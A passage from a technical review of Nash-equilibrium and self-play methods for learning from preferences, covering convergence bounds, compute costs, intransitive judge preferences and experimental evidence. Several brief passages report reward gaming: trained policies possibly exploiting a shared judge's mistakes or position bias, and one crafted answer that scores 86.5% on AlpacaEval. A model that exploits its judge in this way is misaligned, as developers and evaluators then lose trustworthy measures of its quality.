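The rates so far depend on M, the largest payoff, so they are no better for a game that scores almost explain than for a cycle. Koriyama and Liang replace M with the additive defect D, the payoff's distance from the nearest additive one. Their algorithm also looks ahead. In each step, it finds the opponent's best response to the current policy under the KL penalty, and then moves the policy part of the way towards its own best response to that opponent. With the right step size, each step multiplies the divergence from the penalised equilibrium by at most

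1/(1 + β²/D²).

This is the formula for magnetic mirror descent with D in place of M.

In the three-judge cycle, D and M are both 1/6, so the new bound is no better. With β = 0.1, each step multiplies the divergence by about 0.74, so reducing it a hundredfold takes 15 steps. With β = 0.01, the factor is 0.996, and the same reduction takes about 1,280 steps. EGPO with the larger step size would need about 80 steps.

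When scores explain most of the preferences, the bound that uses the defect D is tighter than the one that uses M. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, D is 0.027 and M is 0.381. With β = 0.1, the bound that uses M gives about 70 steps to reduce the divergence a hundredfold, and the bound that uses D gives 2.

A developer has to know D to get this speed, because the right step size depends on it. D is hard to calculate for language models, and a sample of triples gives only a lower bound. Each step also uses a geometric mixture of two policies, which takes a lot of computation to sample from. Koriyama and Liang know of no way to guarantee linear convergence for every game without such a mixture.

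If D is smaller than β, the mixture is unnecessary. The two players can take turns giving their best responses under the KL penalty, and each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by at most D/β. For this condition to hold, β must exceed 1/6 in the cycle but only 0.027 in the Bradley-Terry example.

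## What does a training step cost in samples, comparisons and memory?

The step counts so far assume exact win rates, which would require comparing every possible response with every other. A real training step estimates win rates from a few sampled responses. The resources it needs depend on how many responses the model writes, how many comparisons the judge makes and how many networks must fit in memory.

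### Scores and comparisons

Suppose the policy generates K responses to a prompt. A reward model scores each response once, so it needs K evaluations. A preference model that compares two responses at a time needs K(K−1)/2 evaluations to cover every pair. For K = 8 that is 28 evaluations instead of 8, and for K = 64 it is 2,016 instead of 64. Each evaluation also has a longer input, because it includes the prompt and two responses instead of one. Over all the pairs, the preference model processes each response K − 1 times.

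A judge may also favour whichever response comes first. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore has its judge assess each pair in both orders and adds up the scores, which doubles the counts to 56 and 4,032.

The developer doesn't have to compare every pair. In the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues draw one response y from the current policy and one response y' from the opponent, then change the log-probability of y in proportion to P(y ≻ y') − 1/2, minus a term for the KL penalty. Averaged over many draws, this gives the same update as the exact win rate. In self-play, the developer could split eight responses into four separate pairs and make four comparisons, since each comparison gives a result for both responses. Comparing more pairs would only reduce noise.

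### Noise from few opponents

An estimated win rate varies with the opponents sampled, whereas a reward model gives a response the same score whatever else the policy writes. In the three-judge cycle with the policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the true win rates of y₃ and y₂ differ by only 0.083. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimate for y₃.

| Opponents | Judge returns a probability | Judge returns only a winner |
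|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 7 (K = 8) | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 63 (K = 64) | 0.02 | 0.06 |

With eight responses and a judge that only names winners, the noise is more than twice the gap the step is supposed to detect. The noise averages out over many prompts and steps, but the developer has to use larger batches or smaller steps. Some judges also give different answers when shown the same pair again. *RRC* (2026) runs the judge several times on each pair and takes the majority vote, which multiplies the number of calls.

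### Opponent responses and memory

A win rate against the current policy goes out of date as the policy changes, so the developer needs fresh opponent responses. Self-play requires no extra samples for this, because the K responses serve as one another's opponents. DNO draws its responses only at the start of each round, and Tsai and colleagues note that these responses become less representative of the policy as the round proceeds.

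The two-player game needs little more memory than reward-based training. Training a model with 7 billion parameters by a common recipe takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes, for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. A frozen copy needs only the weights, about 14 gigabytes. Reward-based training already holds a frozen reference policy and a judge. Self-play adds no network to these, and neither does Nash-MD, which builds its opponent from the current policy and the reference. An opponent whose weights are a moving average of the policy's past weights needs one more frozen copy.

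*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* uses a frozen copy of this kind and lists the extra memory as a limitation, but calls it marginal because the copy needs no gradients. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the extra memory negligible. It trains small matrices added to a frozen network, so two policies can share the network and differ only in those matrices. Tsai and colleagues get their reference policy by switching the matrices off. Only methods that play against a mixture of all past policies have to store every checkpoint.

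In a symmetric game, a policy's expected reward against itself is always 1/2, so self-play doesn't need a critic to estimate it. Self-play can therefore use less memory than PPO, whose critic takes another 112 gigabytes to train if it is as large as the policy. Some reward-based methods don't use a critic either.

### Sampling from a geometric mixture

Nash-MD's opponent is a geometric mixture of two models, which is hard to sample from. Its probabilities sum to 1 only after rescaling over all possible responses. To draw even the first token correctly, a sampler would need to know, for each possible token, the total weight of all responses that begin with it. An ordinary mixture would be easy to sample from, because the developer could pick one of the two models at random and generate the whole response with it.

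Munos and colleagues instead mix one token at a time. At each position they run both models, average their logits (which a softmax turns into next-token probabilities), and draw the next token from the result. This requires rescaling only over the vocabulary, but it produces a different distribution. Suppose there are three two-token responses and both models get equal weight.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Exact mixture | Token by token |
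|---|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| a d | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| b e | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.50 |

Both models begin with "a" half the time, so the token-by-token sampler does too. The exact mixture begins with "a" 37.5% of the time, because the models assign different probabilities to what follows it. These differences can build up over a response of several hundred tokens. Munos and colleagues leave the size of the effect to future work, so the convergence proof for Nash-MD does not cover the version they ran. INPO avoids the problem because it doesn't need to sample from the mixture.

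### Embeddings that can represent a cycle

A preference model can represent cycles without reading responses in pairs. The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reads each response once and converts it into a short list of numbers v(y), its embedding. The log-odds that a judge prefers y to y' are then

s(y ≻ y') = ⟨R v(y), v(y')⟩,

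and the preference probability is σ(s). The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. R is a fixed matrix that gives each successive pair of entries a quarter turn, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a).

We can draw a two-entry embedding as an arrow in the plane. The score s is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the probabilities of the two orders sum to 1. Three arrows of length 0.895 at 120 degrees to one another give log-odds of 0.693 for each link, which reproduces the three-judge cycle exactly. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case v(y) = (r(y), 1), where s = r(y) − r(y').

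Running the network, which takes most of the compute, now requires K passes. The inner products add almost no compute. Zhang and colleagues use the average log-odds as the payoff for training the policy. This makes comparing all pairs unnecessary, because a response's average score against the group equals its score against the group's average embedding.

The length of the embeddings limits how complicated the preference cycles can be. Long enough embeddings can reproduce any table of log-odds, but in the worst case the length has to grow with the number of responses, and the experiments used embeddings with only two to eight entries. The network also processes each response separately, so it cannot check one against the other.

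On four sets of comparisons arranged in cycles, a version with 2 billion parameters predicted every preference correctly, while a reward model of the same size got between 50% and 62.9% right. The reward model gives each response a single score, so it can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right. The test used the training dataset with different pairs, so it shows that the model can represent cycles but doesn't show whether it recognises them in new text. On RewardBench, a general test of such models, the 2-billion-parameter version had an average accuracy of 82.3%, against 74.9% for the reward model. With 8 billion parameters, the figures were 91.9% and 90.6%.

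### Win rates within a group

Several 2026 methods use win rates within a group of samples as the reward. They build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples K responses to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, so it needs no critic. In the simplest version, a response's reward is the share of the other K − 1 responses that it beats.

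People usually compare responses because scoring them is unreliable, not because preferences are cyclic. As a policy improves, its responses become more alike, and ArenaRL found that a judge rating them one at a time gives them all nearly the same score, for example 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. The judge's random errors are then about as large as the differences between scores. GRPO usually divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which magnifies these errors when the spread is small.

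Whatever the motive, this is self-play in the preference game. Each comparison distributes one point between two responses, so the rewards in a group always average 1/2, and one response can gain only at the others' expense. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, derive the expected update for rewards that depend on the whole group. For win rates, and without the division by the spread, their formula reduces to

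K · E[P(y ≻ π) ∇ log π(y)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters and y comes from π. Apart from the factor K, this is the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. Gao and colleagues point out that an update of this kind is in general not the gradient of any objective. A developer who adopts within-group win rates to get a better reward signal therefore also takes on the flat training curve and the risk of circling.

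Gao and colleagues mainly study rewards for diverse answers, and they consider GRPO's tournament a mistake for such rewards. Their correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the group's total reward. Within-group win rates always add up to the same total, so the corrected update would be zero on average.

### Partial comparisons

Comparing every other response in the group with a single anchor takes only K − 1 comparisons. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a method that picks the anchor at random from the group. In the three-judge cycle, y₃ looks best when the anchor is y₁, y₁ looks best when the anchor is y₂, and y₂ looks best when the anchor is y₃. The results average out to the correct win rates over many groups, but within a group every response's result depends on the same randomly chosen anchor.

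ArenaRL's anchor is the response the model writes when it always picks the most likely token. Two responses that do equally well against the anchor are hard to tell apart, so ArenaRL uses these results only to seed a knockout tournament, in which the best seeds meet the worst first. When preferences form a cycle, the knockout's ranking depends on the draw. If three responses form a cycle and one goes straight to the final, it always wins, because the only response that could beat it has already lost to the other finalist.

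As soon as the model finishes a response, *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares it with the best, median and worst responses so far. Raw win rates are not comparable because different responses are compared with different opponents, so the method fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results. *RRC* removes cycles with Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that agrees with the most votes. In the three-judge cycle, three rankings tie, so the choice is arbitrary. Both methods use pairwise judgements but discard the cycles that made the minmax problem necessary. *IRPM* (2026) trains a judge to score single responses, so policy training needs no comparisons.

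| Scheme | Judge calls | K = 8 | K = 64 | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | K(K−1)/2 | 28 | 2,016 | Nothing |
| Separate pairs | K/2 | 4 | 32 | Precision |
| One anchor | K − 1 | 7 | 63 | Differences among the rest |
| Three live opponents | 3K − 6 | 18 | 186 | Cycles |
| Seeded knockout | 2(K − 1) | 14 | 126 | Cycles, and detail about early losers |
| Preference embeddings | K | 8 | 64 | Complicated cycles |

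Making fewer judge calls does not reduce time proportionally. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, with eight responses per prompt and a 72-billion-parameter judge. They ran a knockout tournament one to four times per prompt and added up each response's wins.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time |
|---|---|---|
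| Separate ratings (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 hours |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 hours |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 hours |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 hours |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 hours |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 hours |

A single knockout took five times as long as separate ratings, even though it used one fewer call. Each further knockout added only three to five hours. So most of the extra time must come from something other than the number of calls, perhaps longer inputs or rounds that have to wait for one another. Each time comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

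### One query for all the ratings

The practical version of DNO asks the judge to rate all six responses to a prompt in one query, whereas comparing every pair would take 15. The scores can't represent cyclic preferences, as described earlier, and rating six responses at once is a harder task for the judge. Tsai and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes returned fewer than six scores or numbered them inconsistently, and they had to discard those replies. The teacher's answer also always came last, so any position bias in the judge affected it every time.

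In the reported run of three rounds on 63,967 prompts, the whole procedure made about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, roughly half to write the teacher's answers and half to rate responses, and took 35 to 45 hours. In each round, generating responses took three to four hours on four A100 graphics processors, rating took about two hours with parallel requests, and training took six to eight hours. Comparing all pairs would have raised the number of rating calls from about 64,000 to 960,000.

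### Solving the game for each prompt

The method in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* samples N responses, compares every pair, and draws its answer from the equilibrium of the resulting game. One version finds the equilibrium by linear programming, in time that grows as N^3.5. The other averages the policies from an optimistic form of multiplicative weights, whose updates take time proportional to N².

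With 64 samples, the first version raised the win rate against reference summaries of Reddit posts from 62.9% to 73.5%, about the level of a model trained with DPO. Each prompt needs 2,016 comparisons, but each comparison can take fairly little compute, because a judge with 0.4 billion parameters did about as well on this task as one with 8 billion. Training on all of Tsai and colleagues' prompts, with eight responses per prompt and every pair compared, would take about 1.8 million comparisons. The inference-time method uses that many after fewer than 900 user prompts. It also cannot produce a good answer that the model hardly ever writes.

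The theory behind the method suggests that general preferences make this last problem worse. Let ε be the typical error of the preference model and C the inverse of the probability of the rarest response. Given enough samples, the duality gap is at most 3εC, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With a reward model, the corresponding error grows only with the square root of a coverage measure for just the policy the developer wants to match. For real text, C is so large that the bound for general preferences is too loose to be useful, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

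### What any online method pays

PPO with a reward model and online DPO also need fresh responses, a judge and a frozen reference policy. Only training on a fixed dataset avoids generating and judging new responses. An online method that used Tsai and colleagues' ratings as ordinary rewards would go through the same stages, so their 35 to 45 hours are due more to training online than to the minmax problem. Half of the calls went to the teacher's answers, which are not part of the game.

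The table gives a rough estimate of the work per training step, relative to training with a reward model. One unit of work is one forward pass of a network over one token. Generating a token takes one unit, computing its probability under the reference policy takes another, and training on it takes about three. The estimate assumes 200-token prompts, 500-token responses and a judge as large as the policy.

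| Method | K = 8 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-play, separate pairs | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Self-play, preference embeddings | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nash-MD, one opponent response for each trained one | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Self-play, all pairs | 1.83 | 9.83 |
| Self-play, all pairs in both orders | 2.83 | 18.8 |

The cheapest self-play step does no more work than a reward-based one, although its win rates are noisier. Nash-MD takes more computation because it generates separate opponent responses, which requires running two models. The large ratios come from comparing all pairs, and they increase with the size of the judge. For all pairs at K = 8, the ratio rises from 1.83 to 4.3 when the judge is ten times as large as the policy. Yang and colleagues used a judge of roughly that relative size and measured a ratio of 7.7 in training time.

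## Do trained models gain enough to repay the extra computation?

How much a developer can gain from the extra computation depends partly on how far real preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. If scores explain almost every comparison, the game has nearly the same solution as the reward problem.

### How often judges' preferences form cycles

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's verdicts on three answers to the same prompt form a cycle. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a language model compares the answers of two others. They picked four groups of three models and had each judge compare the answers in both orders, twice per order. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions produced a cycle, and the rate was highest when all three models were about equally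 good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% for every group. Coin flips would give 25%, since two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles.

On long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a rate of 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on two public preference datasets. More capable models seem to be more consistent. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. All the judges named above are much less capable than today's best models, so current judges may produce fewer cycles.

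Evidence about human judges is more limited. In *TASTE* (2026), designers judged AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria. If each designer had ranked the designs at random, the majority preferences would have contained a cycle 21.1% of the time. The observed rate was at or below that level on all nine criteria, and significantly below it on four. This suggests that designers share a weak common ranking. Factions with opposed tastes would have pushed the rate above chance. *TASTE* concludes that a Bradley-Terry model should suit such data. But the study covers pictures rather than text, and has only 80 cases per criterion.

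Zhang and colleagues built the cyclic test sets for the General Preference Model by looking for three answers that formed a cycle, such as when A was more honest than B, B more helpful than C, and C more honest than A. The test sets therefore don't help to estimate how common cycles are.

### Noise and position bias

Recorded picks can form a cycle even when the underlying preferences do not. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and give one verdict on each pair of the earlier responses, with scores of 1, 0 and −1, the three verdicts form a cycle 12.7% of the time. That is as high as most of the rates above. Comparing the same three responses repeatedly can show whether cycles come from chance or from cyclic preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both directions of the cycle are equally likely, at 6.4% each, whereas cyclic preferences make one direction more common.

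Position bias can also cause cycles. A judge that always picks the first answer produces a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C and C before A. Averaging over both orders turns these verdicts into ties. For GPT-4-Turbo, this reduced intransitivity by 17% to 44% compared with a random order. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where the order never changed the verdict, so position bias doesn't explain all of them. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order changed at least one verdict on more than 96% of instructions, so its cycles are poor evidence about the answers.

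*AI Revealed Preferences* keeps strongly biased models in its main result, arguing that the origin of a cycle should not matter. Without them, the correlation with capability weakens to −0.60, and the rank correlation is no longer significant. The origin does matter for training, because a developer can remove a position effect by asking the judge in both orders, and a policy trained to the equilibrium of a cycle caused by that effect has only adapted to the judge's error.

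A single model's preferences can also form a cycle like the one among the three judges. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a model may follow one consistent ordering in one sample and a different one in the next, and pooling the samples then produces cycles. Collecting more samples would not remove such a cycle.

Cycles mostly vanish when results are averaged over many prompts. Xu and colleagues found none among the overall win rates of 20 models. The win rates still departed slightly from the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, while GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The cycles on individual prompts are the ones that matter for training, because a policy can choose its answer to each prompt separately.

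### Cycles among random rankings

A theorem seems to show that cycles are almost inevitable. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, consider at least three judges who each draw a random ranking of n responses. In their more general version, called the Luce model, every response has a positive weight λ. A judge fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight among those left. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability that majority preferences contain a cycle is at least

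1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of judges and on the bounds.

The probability rises so fast because a larger set of responses contains more groups of three that could form a cycle. With three judges and equal weights, any three given responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. If we divide the n responses into groups of three, the rankings within different groups are independent, so the probability that no group forms a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). For 300 responses, that is 0.3%.

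But the cycles in this model come from the small number of judges. A judge who draws a ranking in this way prefers y_i to y_j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley-Terry model with log λ as the score, so the preferences of the whole population have no cycles. The majority in a panel of three judges can differ from the population's, but for a fixed set of responses with different weights, the cycles disappear as the panel grows. The theorem therefore shows that no reward model can match every majority verdict of a small panel, not that the population's preferences are cyclic.

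Liu and colleagues also consider populations that need not follow the Luce model. For three responses, they drew the share of judges holding each of the six possible rankings at random, and about 6% of the resulting populations had cyclic preferences. Real populations are unlikely to be spread so evenly over all possible mixes.

Even a genuine cycle has no effect on the unpenalised equilibrium if there is a Condorcet winner.

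### How much the equilibrium could gain

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much a model could gain by playing the equilibrium. Suppose that 8% of prompts have a cycle with two-thirds majorities, and that a model always gives the same answer to each prompt. A rival that gives the winning reply on those prompts and copies the model on the rest wins 51.3% of the time, or 54% if the majorities are unanimous. If the model played the equilibrium on the cyclic prompts, the rival would win 50% of the time in both cases. The true gain may be larger, because a model can give far more than three answers to a prompt, and any of them might belong to a cycle.

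This gain appears only against a rival that has learned to exploit a fixed answer. Comparing the equilibrium policy directly with a model that always gives one answer in the cycle would not reveal it, because the equilibrium policy ties on average with every answer in the cycle.

A pairwise preference model could also help when preferences contain no cycles, by predicting judges better than a reward model does. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, trained both kinds of model to imitate another judge model. The pairwise model, which drops the reward model's Bradley-Terry assumption, was less accurate on data from the OpenAssistant project (80.5% against 82.8%), where annotators' labels form an overall ranking. It was more accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (85.2% against 81.4%), which has no such ranking.

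### The 2023 summarisation experiment

In the first large test of the game on language models, Munos and colleagues compared several opponents. They trained models from the same supervised starting model to summarise Reddit posts, and had PaLM 2 Large judge the results. The weight of the starting model in Nash-MD's mixed opponent can vary from 0, which is self-play, to 1, which is a fixed opponent.

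| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against the reward-trained model | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The 59.8% is the best of six Nash-MD results. The neighbouring setting reached 51.9% and the next 56.1%, which suggests that a difference of several points could be due to chance. Pure self-play roughly tied with reward-based training.

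Training against the fixed starting model looks very ineffective, but the last column suggests that its objective was not the only problem. This method trained the model only to beat the starting model, yet it did so less often than self-play or the reward-trained model, which won 99.0% of the time. The starting model may soon have become too weak an opponent to learn from.

Munos and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the game is better than reward-based training. They say a fair comparison is difficult because one method used a reward model and the other a preference model, and these models may differ in quality. They also did not tune each method's settings. The results contain a cycle in which self-play beat one of the averaged networks, which beat the reward-trained model, which beat self-play. Each margin is only about one percentage point, so the cycle may be noise.

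### Comparisons between game methods

Zhou and colleagues compared EGPO only with other methods for solving the game in their experiments on language models. They used each method to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for ten epochs on prompts from a safety dataset, then kept the two checkpoints from each method that did best against the starting model.

| Method | Win rates of the two checkpoints against the starting model | EGPO's win rates against them |
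|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9%, 77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD, single-step loss | 72.8%, 72.9% | 53–56% |
| Online IPO (close to INPO) | 72.8%, 71.8% | 56–58% |
| MPO | 71.9%, 70.2% | 51–53% |
| Nash-MD, policy gradient | 55.2%, 55.1% | 74% |

EGPO ranked first, but it only narrowly beat MPO head to head. The same small preference model judged outputs in both training and the final comparison, so the results may partly reflect how well each method exploited that model's mistakes. The comparison also included no reward-trained or DPO model, so it can't show whether solving the game was worthwhile.

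The two versions of Nash-MD score almost 18 points apart against the starting model, which is four times EGPO's lead over the better version. Both aim at the same equilibrium, but one uses a loss like IPO's and the other uses a policy gradient from a public software library. Implementation can therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm.

Zhou and colleagues call their judge non-transitive because MPO had a lower win rate than Nash-MD against the starting model but beat Nash-MD directly. Ranking MPO first, Nash-MD second and the starting model third agrees with the majority preference in every pair, so the results contain no cycle. They could occur even if a Bradley-Terry model held on each prompt, because win rates averaged over many prompts need not fit such a model.

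Published benchmark scores also do not show whether trained models gain enough to justify the extra computation. Tsai and colleagues cite a score of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained using INPO with an open preference model as the only judge during training. They also cite 44.7% for SimPO, a relative of DPO that assumes preferences come from underlying scores and does not solve a game. The two runs started from different versions of Llama 3, so the gap may be unrelated to the training objectives.

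### A second look at DNO

Tsai and colleagues published their re-implementation of DNO's practical version in November 2026, using runs from 2024. They report length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, meaning that a regression adjusts the rates for answer length. "Offline DPO" in the table is DPO on a fixed public dataset.

| Model | Before training | Offline DPO | DNO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Larger model of the same family |
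|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 37.0% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% | 41.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 7.1% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 23.1% |

The gains are large, but GPT-4o was the teacher and rater during training, and it also supplied the answers that the trained models were compared against and judged the comparisons. Tsai and colleagues cite research showing that a judge favours models that learned from the judge's own output. When they replaced GPT-4o's ratings with those of a larger open model from the same family as the model being trained, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral 82%, although GPT-4o was still the final judge.

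The answers also grew longer, with Llama's average rising from 2,237 to 3,786 characters and Mistral's from 1,375 to 7,506. The adjustment for length is a statistical estimate that nobody has checked on answers this long. Tsai and colleagues cite a demonstration that a model can score 86.5% on this benchmark by always giving the same specially crafted answer.

They removed parts of the procedure one at a time, in a separate set of runs on the Llama model.

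| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| Without GPT-4o's answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| Without pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Each change lowered the length-adjusted win rate by 6 to 9 points. But the unadjusted win rates stayed within about three points of the full procedure's, so most of the apparent benefit depends on the adjustment. The last version started from a different checkpoint, though the drop was similar when compared with a full run from that checkpoint. Varying the number of responses per prompt from one to seven changed the adjusted win rate by at most 2.1 points, with no trend.

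Each result comes from a single run. Three runs of the full procedure with the same rating margin reached 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7%. The lowest-scoring run used different scripts and a cap on training steps, but the spread across the three is about as large as the effects in the table. Switching between two learning rates changed win rates against an older GPT-4 model by 5 to 10 points.

Practical DNO's training pairs contain no cycles, so none of the gain can come from handling them. Tsai and colleagues say they did not test how the method handles intransitive preferences.

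### When optimisation matters more than the objective

Zhang and Ranganath tested whether a better objective produces a better model. They used PPO to train a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters to beat the version it started from, and varied the payoff, the strength of the KL penalty and the judge used in training. The payoff was the win probability, its logarithm or the log-odds. The judge was a reward model, a pairwise preference model or the same judge that scored the final test. This gave 36 settings on each of two datasets.

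No payoff, judge or penalty was consistently best. In 19 of the 72 settings, the trained model lost to the model it started from more than half the time.

| Judge used in training | Average win rate, Anthropic data | Average win rate, OpenAssistant data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 55.9% | 59.3% |
| Pairwise preference model | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| The judge that scored the test | 51.7% | 55.6% |

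Models trained for exactly what the test rewards did worst on both datasets, although they should have done best. The training loss predicted the win rate much better than the choice of judge, payoff or penalty did. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that how well the optimisation succeeds matters more than the details of the objective, and they suggest running several random seeds. Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers and DPO with a strong penalty both came close to the win rates that theory predicts for them, but reward-based training with PPO fell well short.

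This isn't evidence against the minmax objective in particular, because Zhang and Ranganath count ordinary reward-based training among the methods that aim at win rate, and they used a fixed opponent in all their runs. But if PPO often fails against a fixed opponent, an opponent that changes during training is unlikely to make success easier. Their model was also small and old by current standards, and better-tuned reinforcement learning may be more reliable.

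### Has any experiment isolated the equilibrium?

Unlike training on a fixed dataset, online game methods generate fresh responses, and some also add answers from a stronger model. Either change can improve a model even without the game objective. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2024 study that attributes the advantage of online over offline training mainly to fresh samples from the current policy. Another study they cite found that refreshing the samples every few updates worked as well as refreshing them continuously. They also cite evidence that supervised training on GPT-4's answers can outperform more elaborate pipelines that use feedback from a model.

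Their own runs leave these explanations open. Without GPT-4o's answers, DNO scored 37.0%, the same as offline DPO, but the two runs used different data and amounts of training, so the match may be a coincidence. Tsai and colleagues list two controls they did not run: offline DPO with the same training budget, and offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round. The second would show whether later rounds add anything beyond one batch of teacher-rated data.

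The experiment of Munos and colleagues comes closer, because its game methods shared a preference model, fresh sampling and training settings, and differed only in the opponent. Training against an opponent that was updated during training worked clearly better than training against a fixed one, with self-play beating the fixed-opponent model 78.9% of the time. But an updated opponent also stays strong enough to learn from, which would help even if scoring each response separately could explain every preference. The comparison therefore cannot show that reaching an equilibrium caused the improvement.

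A test that isolates the effect of the equilibrium would start with a judge whose preferences remain cyclic when it sees each pair repeatedly and in both orders. The experimenter would fit a reward model and a preference model to the same comparisons, then train a policy with each model, using the same fresh sampling, computation and number of seeds. Finally, the experimenter would train a new rival against each policy, because direct contests between the two policies can miss the equilibrium's benefit. None of the language model experiments described here includes this last step.

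The extra computation could instead go to more training rounds. In the DNO runs on Llama, a second round raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.6 points and a third raised it by 3.7. These gains are similar in size to the earlier estimate of how much cycles could matter, although the two are on different scales. More seeds or a better judge might also help more than getting closer to equilibrium.

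Laboratories publish little about which objective they use to learn from preferences. Of the two models mentioned at the start, Olmo 3 uses DPO, while Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Opus 5 are consistent with either approach.
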